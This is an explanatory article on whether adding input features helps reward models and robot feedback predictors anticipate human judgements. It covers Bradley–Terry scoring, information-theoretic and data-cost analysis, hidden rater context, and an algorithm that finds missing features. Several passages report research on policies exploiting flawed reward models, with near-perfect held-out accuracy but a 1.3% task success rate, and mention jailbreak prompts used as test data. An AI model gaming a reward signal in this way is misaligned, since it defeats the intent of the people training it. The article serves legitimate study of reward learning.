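# Whether adding features to a learned reward model's input improves prediction of human feedback

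## How a model predicts human feedback from features

Developers often want an AI system to act in ways that people approve of, but they cannot write a rule in advance for every case. Instead, they often collect human judgements on a sample of the system's behaviour, then train a second model to estimate how people would judge the rest. Any model that does this is a feedback predictor. The best-known kind is the reward model, which is trained to score behaviour so that its scores predict human judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a widespread method for tuning chatbots, developers then train a language model further towards answers with high scores.

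A feedback predictor can use only the properties that its designers measure and give it as input. Each of these properties is called a feature, and together they form the feature set. If people judge by something outside the feature set, their feedback looks partly random, however long the predictor is trained. Adding a feature that captures what people are judging by can make their feedback more predictable, but a poorly chosen feature requires more training data and can make predictions worse.

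### Forms of feedback

The simplest kind of feedback is permission to act, as in *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020), which simulates a robot delivering packages on a college campus under a human supervisor. For some actions, the robot has to ask first, and the supervisor approves or disapproves. For others, it acts while the supervisor watches and either takes control or does nothing, which also counts as a signal. The feedback predictor is an ordinary classifier that computes a probability for each of these four signals from the situation and the intended action. It is trained on past cases to give high probabilities to the signals the supervisor actually gave.

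A rating is a number on a scale, say from 1 to 10. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on six kinds of simulated feedback, and for ratings they minimised the squared difference between the rating and the model's score. Researchers more often ask for a choice between two options, because they assume people find it easier to compare two things than to grade one. Other kinds of feedback can be converted into such choices. When somebody corrects a robot's movement, for instance, Metz and colleagues treat the corrected movement as preferred to the original.

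*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats nearly all human feedback as a choice from a set of options. For example, a person who hits a robot's off switch could have left it running, so the act amounts to a choice between stopping the robot and letting it continue. On this account, the main task is to identify the options the person passed over.

Unlike a reward model, the delivery robot's classifier only estimates how the supervisor will respond. The robot's planner already has a cost for every action and uses these estimates to work out when to ask for help. In *Competence-Aware Systems*, Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2022) count it as an advantage that such a robot can respect a restriction without representing the reason for it. A reward model's errors are more open to exploitation, because another system will search for whatever behaviour gets the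 highest score.

### The Bradley–Terry formula

For choices between two options, most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are the two options, such as two answers to the same question, and $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the reward model's scores for them. The sign $\succ$ means "preferred to", so $P(A \succ B)$ is the probability that the person picks $A$. The number $e$ is about 2.718, and $\sigma$, the logistic function, converts any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point for $A$ gives 73%, two points 88% and three points 95%.

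*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) applies the same formula to robots. $A$ and $B$ are two recorded movements, and $r$ is the sum of the rewards over all the steps of each. Jeon and colleagues also multiply the scores by a coefficient $\beta$ for how reliably the person picks the better option. At $\beta = 0$ the person is equally likely to pick either option, and when $\beta$ is large they pick the better one almost every time.

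To train the model, developers compute the penalty $-\log \sigma(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected}))$ for each pair of answers in which a person chose one and rejected the other. If the model scores the chosen answer two points higher, the penalty is about 0.13. If it scores the rejected one two points higher, the penalty is about 2.13. Training lowers the average penalty over all pairs. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on differences between scores.

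The predicted probabilities depend only on the difference between the answers' scores. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding the same constant to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A rater's age is the same for both answers, so if age simply adds something to the score, it cancels out. Age can alter the prediction only by changing how much some other feature counts, as it would if older raters cared more about the length of an answer.

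A reward model doesn't have to use this formula. Sun and Shen (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model only has to rank answers correctly, and that an off-the-shelf binary classifier can do this too.

### What a feature is

For a robot, features are state variables, the entries in its description of where it is and what is in front of it. A follow-up study by Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, *Improving Competence via Iterative State Space Refinement*, lists them for the campus robot. They include its location, its heading and the hour of the day. At a crosswalk, the robot can also use the traffic, the visibility, and whether the street is one-way or two-way. At a door, it can use the door's size and colour, whether it is open, and whether it has a handle. The robot starts with only a few of these features in its planning model,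 although its sensors could supply them all.

Lambert describes the usual reward model for a chatbot as a language model that reads the question and answer together, with a small extra layer that converts its final internal state into one number. The network forms its own features from the words, without a list from developers. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) treats the ideal score as a weighted sum of the answer's qualities, and describes this score as hard to learn because a preference label records which answer won but not which quality decided it. Here, "adding a feature" can mean putting more text into the input, or measuring a named property and giving the predictor the result as a number. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) does both. It predicts which of two chatbot answers a user will prefer, one written with access to stored facts about the user and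 one without. An evaluator receives those facts along with the answers, and in one experiment it compared the answers on twelve measured properties, three of which concerned the use of memory.

The input can also include facts about the person who judges. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model to predict how particular individuals would rate texts for offensiveness, politeness and similar qualities. A line above each text gave the rater's race, age, gender and education, a number identifying the rater, or both.

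Their results also illustrate why it matters what the input already contains. Adding the four demographic facts made no substantial difference once the input included the rater's number. The number already identified the individual, so the facts repeated information that the input held in another form. In the memory study, a score for whether an answer's personal assumptions fit the stored facts adds information that the question and answers alone do not contain. The study's count of headings adds no new information, because the headings can be counted from the answers.

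Restating a property of the text as a number can still help a small model, or one with few training examples, because it may fail to extract that property from the raw text. Only new information could help a predictor that already made perfect use of the text.

### The door that is sometimes forbidden

Suppose the campus robot repeatedly asks whether it may open closed doors, and the supervisor says yes about half the time. The supervisor allows light doors and refuses those too heavy for the robot to open without damaging itself. The robot records that a door is closed but not how heavy it is. Identical entries in its data therefore have opposite answers, and the best possible prediction from those entries is 50–50, no matter how many more answers the robot collects.

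The door's weight is a missing feature, which is a property that influences the person's feedback but is not in the feature set. In Basich and colleagues' example, the robot can predict the feedback once it adds the door's size as a feature, because light doors have 100% approval and heavy doors have 100% disapproval.

A supervisor's feedback at doors can look random either because the supervisor decides at random or because the decisions depend on a feature the model lacks. Telling these cases apart requires an assumption about consistency, the probability that a person gives the same feedback whenever everything they attend to is the same. If consistency is high and the feedback still looks random, the feature set is missing something. Basich and colleagues used this inference to build an algorithm that searches the robot's unused features for the missing one. The search can fail, for example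 when a supervisor refuses because of black ice on a sidewalk that the robot's sensors can't detect.

The assumption is less likely to hold for human preference data. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that preference labels are judgements people make under time pressure and from ambiguous instructions, and that two reasonable raters may disagree. When a dataset pools labels from many raters, the missing feature may be the rater's identity.

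### Measuring whether prediction improved

Held-out accuracy is the share of correct predictions on feedback that was not in the training data. If that feedback covers new texts but comes from the same raters, high accuracy is weak evidence that the model can predict feedback from new raters.

Log loss is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the predictor gave to the actual feedback. It reflects changes in probability that accuracy doesn't. For example, if a new feature raises $p$ from 0.6 to 0.9 for a correct prediction, accuracy stays the same, but the loss on that case falls from 0.51 to 0.11.

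The Matthews correlation coefficient scores a yes-or-no predictor on all its correct and incorrect answers, from −1 (always wrong) to +1 (always right), with 0 meaning no better than chance. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, recommend it because it is high only when the predictor does well on both the "yes" cases and the "no" cases. If a supervisor approves 95 out of 100 street crossings, a predictor that always answers "approve" is 95% accurate, but its Matthews coefficient is zero by convention and it misses all five refusals, which are the cases a safety engineer cares about.

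The noise ceiling is the best accuracy any predictor could reach, given how inconsistent the feedback is. Researchers often estimate it by asking people the same question twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, held-out accuracy was 67.0% with only the general features of the answers and 72.8% with the memory features added. Some participants returned three days later and chose the same side in 73.9% of the comparisons where their first preference had been strong. The paper describes its model as approaching this consistency, which makes it sound as if little room for improvement remains.

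A predictor could probably score higher than the 73.9% agreement between sessions, because noise in both sessions lowers their agreement, while a prediction is affected by noise in only one. If people express their settled preference 85% of the time, with independent errors in each session, two sessions would agree about 74% of the time, but a predictor that always named the settled preference would score 85%. The 73.9% also comes from only 46 repeated judgements.

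When several people judge the same item, a model's accuracy can be compared with more than one ceiling. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) computes two, one for a typical single rater's agreement with the others and one for an ideal model free of any rater's noise. A model can in principle exceed the first. In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) report that a model trained on professional designers' choices between images reached an accuracy of 0.611, against a single-rater ceiling of 0.741. That ceiling is therefore better read as human-level performance than as a hard limit. The model may fall short of it because it lacks a feature or just because it lacks data.

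The ceiling on how well a model can predict feedback also depends on the model's input. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) applies its ceiling only to models that use the same kind of input and predict the same population of raters. New information can raise the ceiling. At the closed doors, no predictor without the weight can beat 50%, but with the weight the ceiling rises to whatever the supervisor's consistency allows. A feature that only restates the input can at most bring a predictor closer to its existing ceiling.

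### Prediction, cost and behaviour

A feature that raises held-out accuracy may still not be worth adding. The campus robot plans over every combination of feature values, so each added yes-or-no feature can double the number of situations it has to plan for. Basich and colleagues therefore start it with a small feature set. For a chatbot, an added feature may require extra computation for every score, or the collection of personal information that users would rather keep private. How much accuracy justifies these drawbacks depends on the use.

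Better prediction also does not guarantee that a system trained on the reward model will behave better. Tien and colleagues trained a reward model for a simulated robot that scratches an itch on a person's arm. The model predicted 92.8% of held-out comparisons correctly, but the robot trained to maximise its scores succeeded in 1.3% of attempts, against 97% for a robot trained on the true reward. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* measures how well the model predicts users' choices, and leaves for future work whether a chatbot trained on those predictions would use its memories better.

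## When an extra feature can help, and what it costs in data

When a reward model is trained on only a few hundred labels, adding a feature can make its predictions worse, because the error in estimating the feature's effect can outweigh the information the feature adds. With unlimited data, that error disappears and the feature's value depends only on the information it adds.

### The value of a feature with unlimited data

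Suppose a predictor estimates feedback $Y$ from features $X$, and a designer adds a new feature $Z$. With unlimited data, the best predictor given both $X$ and $Z$ can't do worse than the best one given $X$ alone, because a predictor given both can still use only $X$.

For log loss, the size of the improvement has an exact formula. A predictor's expected log loss is the entropy of the feedback, which measures how uncertain the feedback really is, plus a penalty for giving the wrong probabilities. This penalty, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is never negative, and it is zero when the predictor gives the true probabilities. The lowest possible loss is therefore the entropy that remains once the features are known, written $H(Y \mid X)$. Adding $Z$ lowers it by the conditional mutual information between the feedback and the new feature, given the old ones:

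$$I(Y; Z \mid X) = H(Y \mid X) - H(Y \mid X, Z)$$

*From Association to Decision Value* (2026) uses this identity to measure how much knowing a robot's goal helps predict a demonstrator's actions. According to the paper, the result applies to ideal predictors and implies nothing about learning from finite data or whether the actions are correct.

Take the campus robot at its closed doors again, this time with a slightly inconsistent supervisor. Half the doors are light, and the supervisor approves opening them 95% of the time. The other half are heavy, and the supervisor approves 5% of the time. Without the weight, the robot's best accuracy is 50% and its uncertainty is 1 bit, the same as for a fair coin toss. With the weight, it can predict approval at light doors and refusal at heavy ones, and be right 95% of the time. The remaining uncertainty is

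$$-0.95 \log_2 0.95 - 0.05 \log_2 0.05 \approx 0.29 \text{ bits}.$$

The weight is therefore worth about 0.71 bits per answer. In nats, the unit that natural logarithms give, that is 0.49.

This gain is an average, and the feature makes some predictions worse. When the supervisor unexpectedly approves a heavy door, the predictor given the weight has assigned that answer a probability of only 5%, so its loss is 4.3 bits, compared with 1 bit for the predictor without the weight. *Estimating Conditional Mutual Information for Dynamic Feature Selection* (2023) proves that for ideal predictors, the average reduction in loss equals the conditional mutual information. Developers can therefore estimate a feature's value by comparing the average losses of two well-trained predictors, one with the feature and one without.

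If the supervisor approved 60% of heavy doors instead of 5%, the best guess would be "approve" at every door, and accuracy would be 77.5% with or without the weight. The weight would still provide 0.14 bits of information about the supervisor's decision, and the robot could use it to ask first at heavy doors, where refusals are common.

There is also a theoretical reason to measure the benefit in log loss. Processing a feature, for example by rounding it, cannot increase the information it holds about the feedback. *On Experiments* (2025) derives this well-known fact from a more general theorem. In *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information*, Jiao, Courtade and colleagues (2014) prove that log loss is the only loss that meets a requirement of this kind when the feedback has more than two possible values. For yes-or-no feedback, other losses meet it too.

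A relevant feature doesn't improve prediction if the input already holds the same information in another form, as with the demographic facts once Orlikowski and colleagues had added the rater's number. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) encountered this problem with HH-RLHF, a public dataset of chatbot comparisons. Raters judged one part of it by helpfulness and the other by harmlessness, and the reward models weren't given the criterion. But the models could infer it from the prompt, because most prompts in the harmlessness part were attempts to provoke bad behaviour. To hide the criterion, the researchers had a language model relabel half of the data by the opposite one.

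Partial overlap between inputs is less of a problem than complete overlap. *A Rigorous Information-Theoretic Definition of Redundancy and Relevancy in Feature Selection* (2021) reports simulations in which two inputs were purely redundant only when they were perfectly correlated.

### Features that are useless alone and decisive together

Suppose the robot uses a narrow path that is one-way northbound in the morning and southbound in the afternoon. The supervisor approves trips that go the right way:

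| | Morning | Afternoon |
|---|---|---|
| Heading north | approve | refuse |
| Heading south | refuse | approve |

If all four situations are equally common, the chance of approval is 50% given only the heading or only the time of day. With both features, the robot can predict every answer. *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (2012) gives the abstract version of this example, in which each input alone carries 0 bits about the outcome and the two together carry 1 bit.

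A search that tests one feature at a time would reject two features that are informative only together. *All-relevant feature selection using multidimensional filters with exhaustive search* (2017) gives an example with two independent yes-or-no variables and an outcome that depends, with some noise, on whether they are equal. The variables showed up as relevant only when tested as a pair. But the number of tests grows quickly with group size. With 30 unused features, there are 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three.

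Perfect cancellation also depends on how evenly the data cover the situations. If 70% of the robot's trips went north at all hours, the supervisor would approve 70% of morning trips and 30% of afternoon trips. The time of day alone would give about 0.12 bits of information about approval, so a search that tests features one at a time could find it. Adding the heading would then remove all the remaining uncertainty.

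### Features shared by both options

In a Bradley–Terry model, the rater's age cancels out if its only effect is to add the same amount to both answers' scores, and collecting more comparisons can't reveal that amount. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, states the general rule that a judge's characteristics can enter such a model only through interactions with the options. Suppose a reward model scores an answer by its length $x$, with weight $w$. Adding a term $v \cdot \text{age} \cdot x$ creates an interaction, and the difference between two answers' scores becomes $(w + v \cdot \text{age})(x_A - x_B)$. If length is in hundreds of words, $w = 1$ and $v = -0.02$, then when one answer is 100 words longer than the other, a 20-year-old would choose it 65% of the time and a 70-year-old 40% of the time.

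Cattelan's review illustrates such interactions with a survey of 303 students in Vienna, who chose between pairs of foreign universities for a semester abroad. Knowing French cannot make a student prefer all the universities at once, but it can favour Paris. For a management student who knows English, the fitted model gives a 71% chance of choosing London over Paris and a 19% chance of choosing Paris. If the student also knows French, the figures are 46% and 41%. (The rest is the chance of no preference.)

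A reward model can also use facts about the rater to set a reliability coefficient like Jeon and colleagues' $\beta$, as in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025). If one answer's reward is two points higher than the other's, lowering the coefficient from 1 to 0.5 reduces the chance that the rater picks it from 88% to 73%. A rater with a negative coefficient tends to choose the worse answer.

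The cancellation applies only to comparisons. If people give ratings, as in Orlikowski and colleagues' experiments, age can have a direct effect, because older raters might give higher numbers overall.

### The data cost of a table

The simplest feedback predictor is a table with one cell for each combination of feature values. Each cell has one free parameter, the estimated probability of approval. A new feature splits the cells, so each estimate is based on fewer examples.

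*Nearly Minimax Discrete Distribution Estimation in Kullback-Leibler Divergence with High Probability* (2025) gives a standard result for this kind of estimate. When a quantity has $K$ possible values, the best method's worst-case expected loss exceeds the ideal by about $(K-1)/(2n)$ nats after $n$ examples. For yes-or-no feedback, $K = 2$, so a cell with $n_j$ examples loses about $1/(2n_j)$ on each prediction. That cell accounts for a share $n_j/n$ of all predictions. Its contribution to the average is therefore $1/(2n)$, whatever its size, and a table with $k$ cells loses about

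$$\frac{k}{2n} \text{ nats}.$$

An added feature pays for itself only if its conditional mutual information exceeds the extra cost:

$$I(Y; Z \mid X) > \frac{\text{extra parameters}}{2n}$$

Suppose a feature with six values expands a table from 10 cells to 60 and gains 0.01 nats before estimation error is counted. With one free parameter per cell, estimating the 50 extra parameters adds $50/(2n)$ nats of error, where $n$ is the number of examples, so the feature improves prediction only with more than 2,500 examples. If the feedback has four possible signals, as it does for the campus robot, each cell has three free parameters and the threshold rises to 7,500. The added error grows quickly in large tables. Ten yes-or-no features make 1,024 cells, and an eleventh adds another 1,024. With 10,000 examples of yes-or-no feedback, the eleventh feature would have to gain more than 0.05 nats to improve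 prediction.

The approximation describes what happens as $n$ grows while the number of cells stays fixed, so it requires many examples in each cell. For the door's weight, with a gain of 0.49 nats and one extra parameter, the formula gives a requirement of two examples, which is clearly too few.

Raw frequencies are especially risky in cells with few examples. If the supervisor has approved all five requests in a cell, the raw frequencies give refusal a probability of zero, so the first refusal produces an infinite log loss. *Uniform Discrete Diffusion Models are Minimax Optimal for Estimating Distributions* (2026) notes that the expected loss of raw frequencies is generally infinite for this reason. A common remedy is to add one imaginary approval and one imaginary refusal to every cell, which would lower the estimated approval rate here from 100% to 86%.

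Developers have to estimate the conditional mutual information, so they also need a statistical test to tell whether an apparent gain is real or due to chance.

### The data cost of a linear reward model

A reward model that adds up weighted features needs far fewer parameters than a table. Ten yes-or-no features take ten weights instead of 1,024 cells. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyse such a model with $d$ features and $n$ comparisons. They assume that the true reward is also a weighted sum of these features, and prove that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

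$$\text{error} \le C \sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The error is how far off the estimated difference between two options' scores typically is, over the pairs in the data. $C$ depends on the range of possible scores. Doubling the number of features requires about twice as much data for the same guarantee, and halving the error requires four times as much.

However, a weighted sum of heading and time of day can't represent the rule for the one-way path, so the model needs their product as an additional feature. Including the product of every pair of ten features would add 45 weights, which is still far fewer than the table needs.

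A small error on the pairs in the data also doesn't guarantee good choices elsewhere. The paper constructs a case with four options in which choosing the option with the highest learned score earns, on average, at least 0.1 less than the best reward, however many comparisons the data contain. A more cautious method, which lowers the scores of options that the data cover poorly, shrinks this shortfall towards zero as the number of comparisons grows. Adding a feature whose values are mostly rare in the data carries the same risk of poor choices.

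Extra features require less additional data if most of the features are irrelevant. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, prove that if only $k$ of the $d$ features matter, the best achievable squared error falls from the order of $d/n$ to $(k/n)\log(d/k)$. If 100 of 2,048 features mattered, the error would be about a seventh as large, ignoring constants. In practice, adding a penalty on the size of the weights can get close to this error by pushing many of them to zero.

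Yao and colleagues tested the penalty on a small language model whose last layer has 2,048 features, training only the weights on those features. Accuracy on held-out comparisons rose by at least 3%. The trained model used about 4.5% of the features with 800 comparisons from one dataset, and about 7.5% with 3,200. When they trained the whole network, accuracy rose by only 0.9%. So developers can include many candidate features with moderately more data, as long as training discards most of them.

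Too few features can produce errors that no amount of data will fix. Suppose a reward model's only feature is length. Every rater prefers a 100-word answer to a 110-word answer that contains a mistake, and prefers a correct 300-word answer to both. The longer answer wins two of the three comparisons, and those two have much larger differences in length. The model therefore learns a positive weight on length and wrongly ranks the 110-word answer above the 100-word one. Adding a feature for mistakes would correct this. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) presents a general theorem that such failures can occur for linear reward models with any of a broad class of losses, including the usual one.

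### What the model learns when a feature stays hidden

Suppose a reward model can assign any score to any answer and is trained on unlimited comparisons, but its input lacks a feature that influences the raters. Siththaranjan and colleagues call such influences hidden context. They prove that the model will rank the answers by Borda count, a measure from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that raters prefer it to another answer.

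Halpern and colleagues prove that, after training, the answers' scores must have the same order as their observed win rates. Each answer's average predicted chance of winning must equal its observed win rate, since otherwise a small change in its score would reduce the loss. A higher score always means a higher average predicted chance, and therefore a higher observed win rate.

Consider two groups of raters and three answers. The first group, with 60% of the raters, prefers $A$ to $B$ and $B$ to $C$. The other 40% prefer $B$ to $C$ and $C$ to $A$. The reward model doesn't know who belongs to which group. If all pairs are equally common, the win rates are:

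| Answer | Against $A$ | Against $B$ | Against $C$ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| $B$ | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| $C$ | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

$B$ gets the highest score, although most raters prefer $A$ to it. The fitted Bradley–Terry model gives $B$ a 58% chance of beating $A$, but the true figure is 40%. No set of three scores can reproduce all three percentages. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) shows that in such cases training finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the true probabilities in KL divergence.

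If the raters never saw $C$, the model would rank $A$ first. The learned ranking of two answers can thus depend on which other answers were in the data. Halpern and colleagues add that even near-copies of an existing answer can change the scores, which matters because language models often produce many versions of the same answer. If the model's input included each rater's group, and the effect of group could vary by answer, the model would predict every choice in this example correctly.

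Borda count also doesn't account for the strength of people's preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot. Most of its users have high incomes and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The reward model learns to give that information a low score, although it matters a great deal to the minority who need it.

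When feedback depends on hidden context, such as who the rater is, more comparisons of the same kind may not show which option has the higher average value. Suppose option $A$ is worth 0 to everyone, while $B$ is worth 3 to half the raters and −1 to the rest, for an average of 1. If $B$ were instead worth 1 and −3, its average would be −1, but the raters' choices would still split 50–50. A model trained on accurate numerical ratings could distinguish the two cases. If the effects of hidden context are independent and follow the same distribution for every option, then under mild further conditions the learned ranking matches the ranking by average value.

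Siththaranjan and colleagues showed the effect in a language model using the relabelled HH-RLHF data. They tested reward models on pairs of responses to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers. A model trained only on harmlessness labels preferred the harmful response in 3.7% of pairs, and one trained only on helpfulness labels in 52.4%. A model trained on both, without knowing which criterion applied, preferred the harmful response in 25.1%. They then trained a model to estimate a range of scores for each response, and judged responses by the low end. This reduced the figure to 13.4%, but accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. The relabelling made the criterion harder to infer than in the original data, so the harm from hiding it may be smaller in ordinary training.

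You can't tell from anonymous comparisons whether there is a hidden feature to find. A 50–50 split could mean that every rater chooses at random, that half firmly prefer one answer and half the other, or that nobody has a preference and the form forced a choice. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that no test on such data can reliably tell these cases apart. Asking the same person twice helps distinguish firm preferences from random choice, because raters who choose at random contradict themselves as often as they contradict each other, while raters with firm preferences contradict only each other. Knowing who the rater is can improve the prediction for a given pair only if different people disagree with each other more often than one person does with themselves. Letting raters answer "no preference" identifies the third case.

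## An algorithm that finds missing features from inconsistent feedback

Connor Basich and Shlomo Zilberstein of the University of Massachusetts Amherst, with several colleagues, designed their algorithm to find missing features using the records of a robot that works with one supervisor for months. Unlike anonymous comparisons, these records show how the same person judged the same kind of situation many times.

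### Learning how much to do alone

The algorithm is part of a competence-aware system, a robot or vehicle that learns from feedback how much a person will let it do alone. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, describe a version with four levels of autonomy and four feedback signals:

| Level | What the person does | Possible signals |
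|---|---|---|
| No autonomy | Performs the action | None |
| Verified autonomy | Answers yes or no before the action | Approval, disapproval |
| Supervised autonomy | Watches, ready to take control | Override, no feedback |
| Unsupervised autonomy | Nothing | None |

For each step, the system plans an action and a level at which to perform it. Its feedback predictor, called the feedback profile, gives the probability of each signal for a given state, action and level. The predictor also takes the previous step's level as input, because a person who was already supervising may be less likely to override.

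The planner compares the levels by their expected penalty. In one of Basich and colleagues' driving simulations, the penalty is 10 points if the person takes full control and 1 point if they supervise, plus 10 for each override. If the predicted chance of an override is 20%, supervision has an expected penalty of 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3 points, so the car should drive while the person watches. If the chance is above 90%, handing over control straight away has the lower expected penalty. The system's competence for an action is the level with the lowest expected penalty, given the person's true feedback probabilities. Competence therefore depends partly on the person, and a supervisor who underrates the robot lowers it.

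The system must ask permission before it tries a level that its current rules exclude. In a 2020 simulation of a robot repeating one delivery, the system asked for approval of 45.8% of its actions on the first trip. By trip 150, it performed 87.5% of its actions alone and left the rest to a person.

Basich and colleagues point out that when a feature is missing, such as the weight of the closed doors, the robot will still settle on the level of autonomy that is optimal for the features it has. But it may then rely on a person at doors it could open alone.

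### Finding states where feedback looks random

A state is indiscriminate if, for some action, the feedback profile gives no signal a high probability. In their 2021 paper, Basich and colleagues write the condition as

$$\max_{\sigma} \lambda(\sigma \mid s, a) \le 1 - \delta, \qquad 1 - \epsilon < \delta < 1 - \frac{1}{|\Sigma|}.$$

Here $\lambda(\sigma \mid s, a)$ is the predicted probability of signal $\sigma$ when the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$, $\epsilon$ is the person's consistency, and $|\Sigma|$ is the number of possible signals. The designer chooses the slack $\delta$, and a lower value requires more confident predictions.

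With a consistency of 0.95 and four signals, the slack $\delta$ must be between 0.05 and 0.75, so the confidence threshold $1 - \delta$ is between 25% and 95%. If the threshold were above the person's consistency, the algorithm could flag every state forever, because even a perfect predictor's confidence would stay below the threshold. If it were below 25%, the algorithm would flag nothing, because the most likely of four signals always has a probability of at least 25%.

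The 2020 and 2021 papers both report a slack of 0.95. That would set the threshold at 5%, and the search for features could never start. Since the robot did add features in the experiments, 0.95 is probably the confidence threshold and the slack was 0.05. That value is still at the edge of the allowed range. It can work in the simulations because the supervisor answers at random 5% of the time, and some of those answers are correct by chance. If all four signals are equally likely, the actual consistency is 96.25%.

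This leaves a margin of just over one percentage point. After 100 answers in one state, the standard error of the observed approval rate would be about 1.9 points, so the observed rate could easily fall below the threshold by chance. The algorithm therefore needs a separate check that the apparent inconsistency is real.

In 2020, Basich and colleagues required at least 30 observations of the same state and action. Instead of using a fixed number, the 2021 version calculates, for each signal, how probable the observed feedback would be if that signal were correct and the person had the stated consistency. It flags the state only if the feedback is improbable for every signal. (The paper's text reverses this inequality, but its pseudocode has it right.) For example, if a 95%-consistent supervisor has answered twice at a door, the chance of one approval and one refusal is 9.5%, so a split is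 weak evidence of a missing feature. After ten answers, the chance of an even split is about 1 in 16,000.

Researchers have used a similar idea for robot arms that people correct by pushing them. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) estimates a reliability coefficient, like the $\beta$ in Jeon and colleagues' model, for each push. The estimate should be low when the person is correcting something outside the robot's feature set. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) addresses a related problem, in which the robot has the right features but too little guidance about some of them. The robot asks for demonstrations that target those features.

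### Choosing and testing a feature

Once the algorithm has found the indiscriminate states, it picks one at random and looks for a discriminator, an unused feature or group of features that would improve the feedback profile by at least a set amount.

The 2020 version ranks the candidates by Pearson correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. For each value of a feature, such as "heavy" for a door's size, it finds the signal with the strongest correlation, positive or negative. It then combines these correlations into a score for the feature. For example, if the supervisor approves all light doors and refuses all heavy ones, and the two sizes are equally common, being light has a correlation of 1 with approval. If 80% of the light doors and 20% of the heavy ones are red, being red has a correlation of only 0.6, so size ranks above colour. In the experiments, only the top candidate went on to the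 next stage.

The later versions use minimum redundancy maximum relevance (mRMR), a standard method that favours features that are informative about the feedback and don't repeat each other's information.

Either ranking can miss features that are useful only in combination, such as heading and time of day on the one-way path. For this reason, Basich and colleagues define a discriminator as a set of features, and they suggest searching larger and larger sets until one works.

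For each remaining candidate, the algorithm trains a new feedback profile on three quarters of the data and tests it on the other quarter. It selects the candidate with the highest Matthews coefficient. In 2021, Basich and colleagues accepted that candidate only if

- the new coefficient was above 0.5, and
- it was at least 0.05 higher than the old one.

They wanted to ensure that the new profile was better than chance and at least slightly better than its predecessor. They avoided a stricter rule because it might reject a missing feature that matters in only a small part of the state space, or even a single state.

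Even this lenient rule could reject such a feature. If approvals and refusals are equally common and the profile makes both kinds of mistake equally often, the Matthews coefficient equals one minus twice the error rate, so raising it by 0.05 means correcting 2.5% of the test answers. If a new feature raised the robot's accuracy at one kind of door from 50% to 100%, that kind of door would have to make up at least 5% of the test data for the feature to pass. When several features are missing, the requirement of 0.5 could also lead the rule to reject them, because adding any one of them might leave the coefficient below 0.5.

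In their later driving experiments, Basich and colleagues instead required the new coefficient to be positive and to exceed the old one by 0.2. By the same calculation, the uncertain cases would have to make up at least 20% of the test data.

If the candidate passes, the algorithm adds it to the feature set, recalculates the feedback profile from the stored data and makes a new plan. The supervisor doesn't have to do anything extra. (The 2020 definition also required that a new feature leave no well-predicted state uncertain. The later papers drop this condition because they argue it always holds.) The process, which Basich and colleagues call iterative state space refinement, then repeats.

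The robot's model of the physical world stays the same throughout. This is safe only if that model is accurate wherever the robot may act alone and the supervisor knows the robot well enough to stop it from attempting things it can't do.

### Tests in simulation and on a small robot

The main test, from 2021, used the simulated campus delivery robot. At first, its planner used only crosswalk traffic and whether doors were open. The simulated supervisor also based its feedback on crosswalk visibility, the number of pedestrians, door size, and whether a door opened by pushing or pulling. The supervisor answered randomly 5% of the time.

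Basich and colleagues also included decoys. In one building, the colour of every door matched its size, and the type of street matched the visibility at every crosswalk but one. The robot could identify the real features only by comparing places where they differed from the decoys.

The robot found all four missing features during 200 deliveries between random rooms. It couldn't measure pedestrian numbers, so it added the time of day as a substitute.

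Basich and colleagues measured performance as level-optimality, the share of states in which the robot's plan uses the most efficient suitable level of autonomy. It started at about 93%, because most states contain no door or crosswalk and the robot may act alone there. It rose to about 100% with the feature search and barely changed without it. The gain of about seven points is small, but it comes from the states with obstacles, where a wrong decision carries the most risk. The robot with the search also needed less feedback over time, while the robot without it kept needing feedback at a constant rate.

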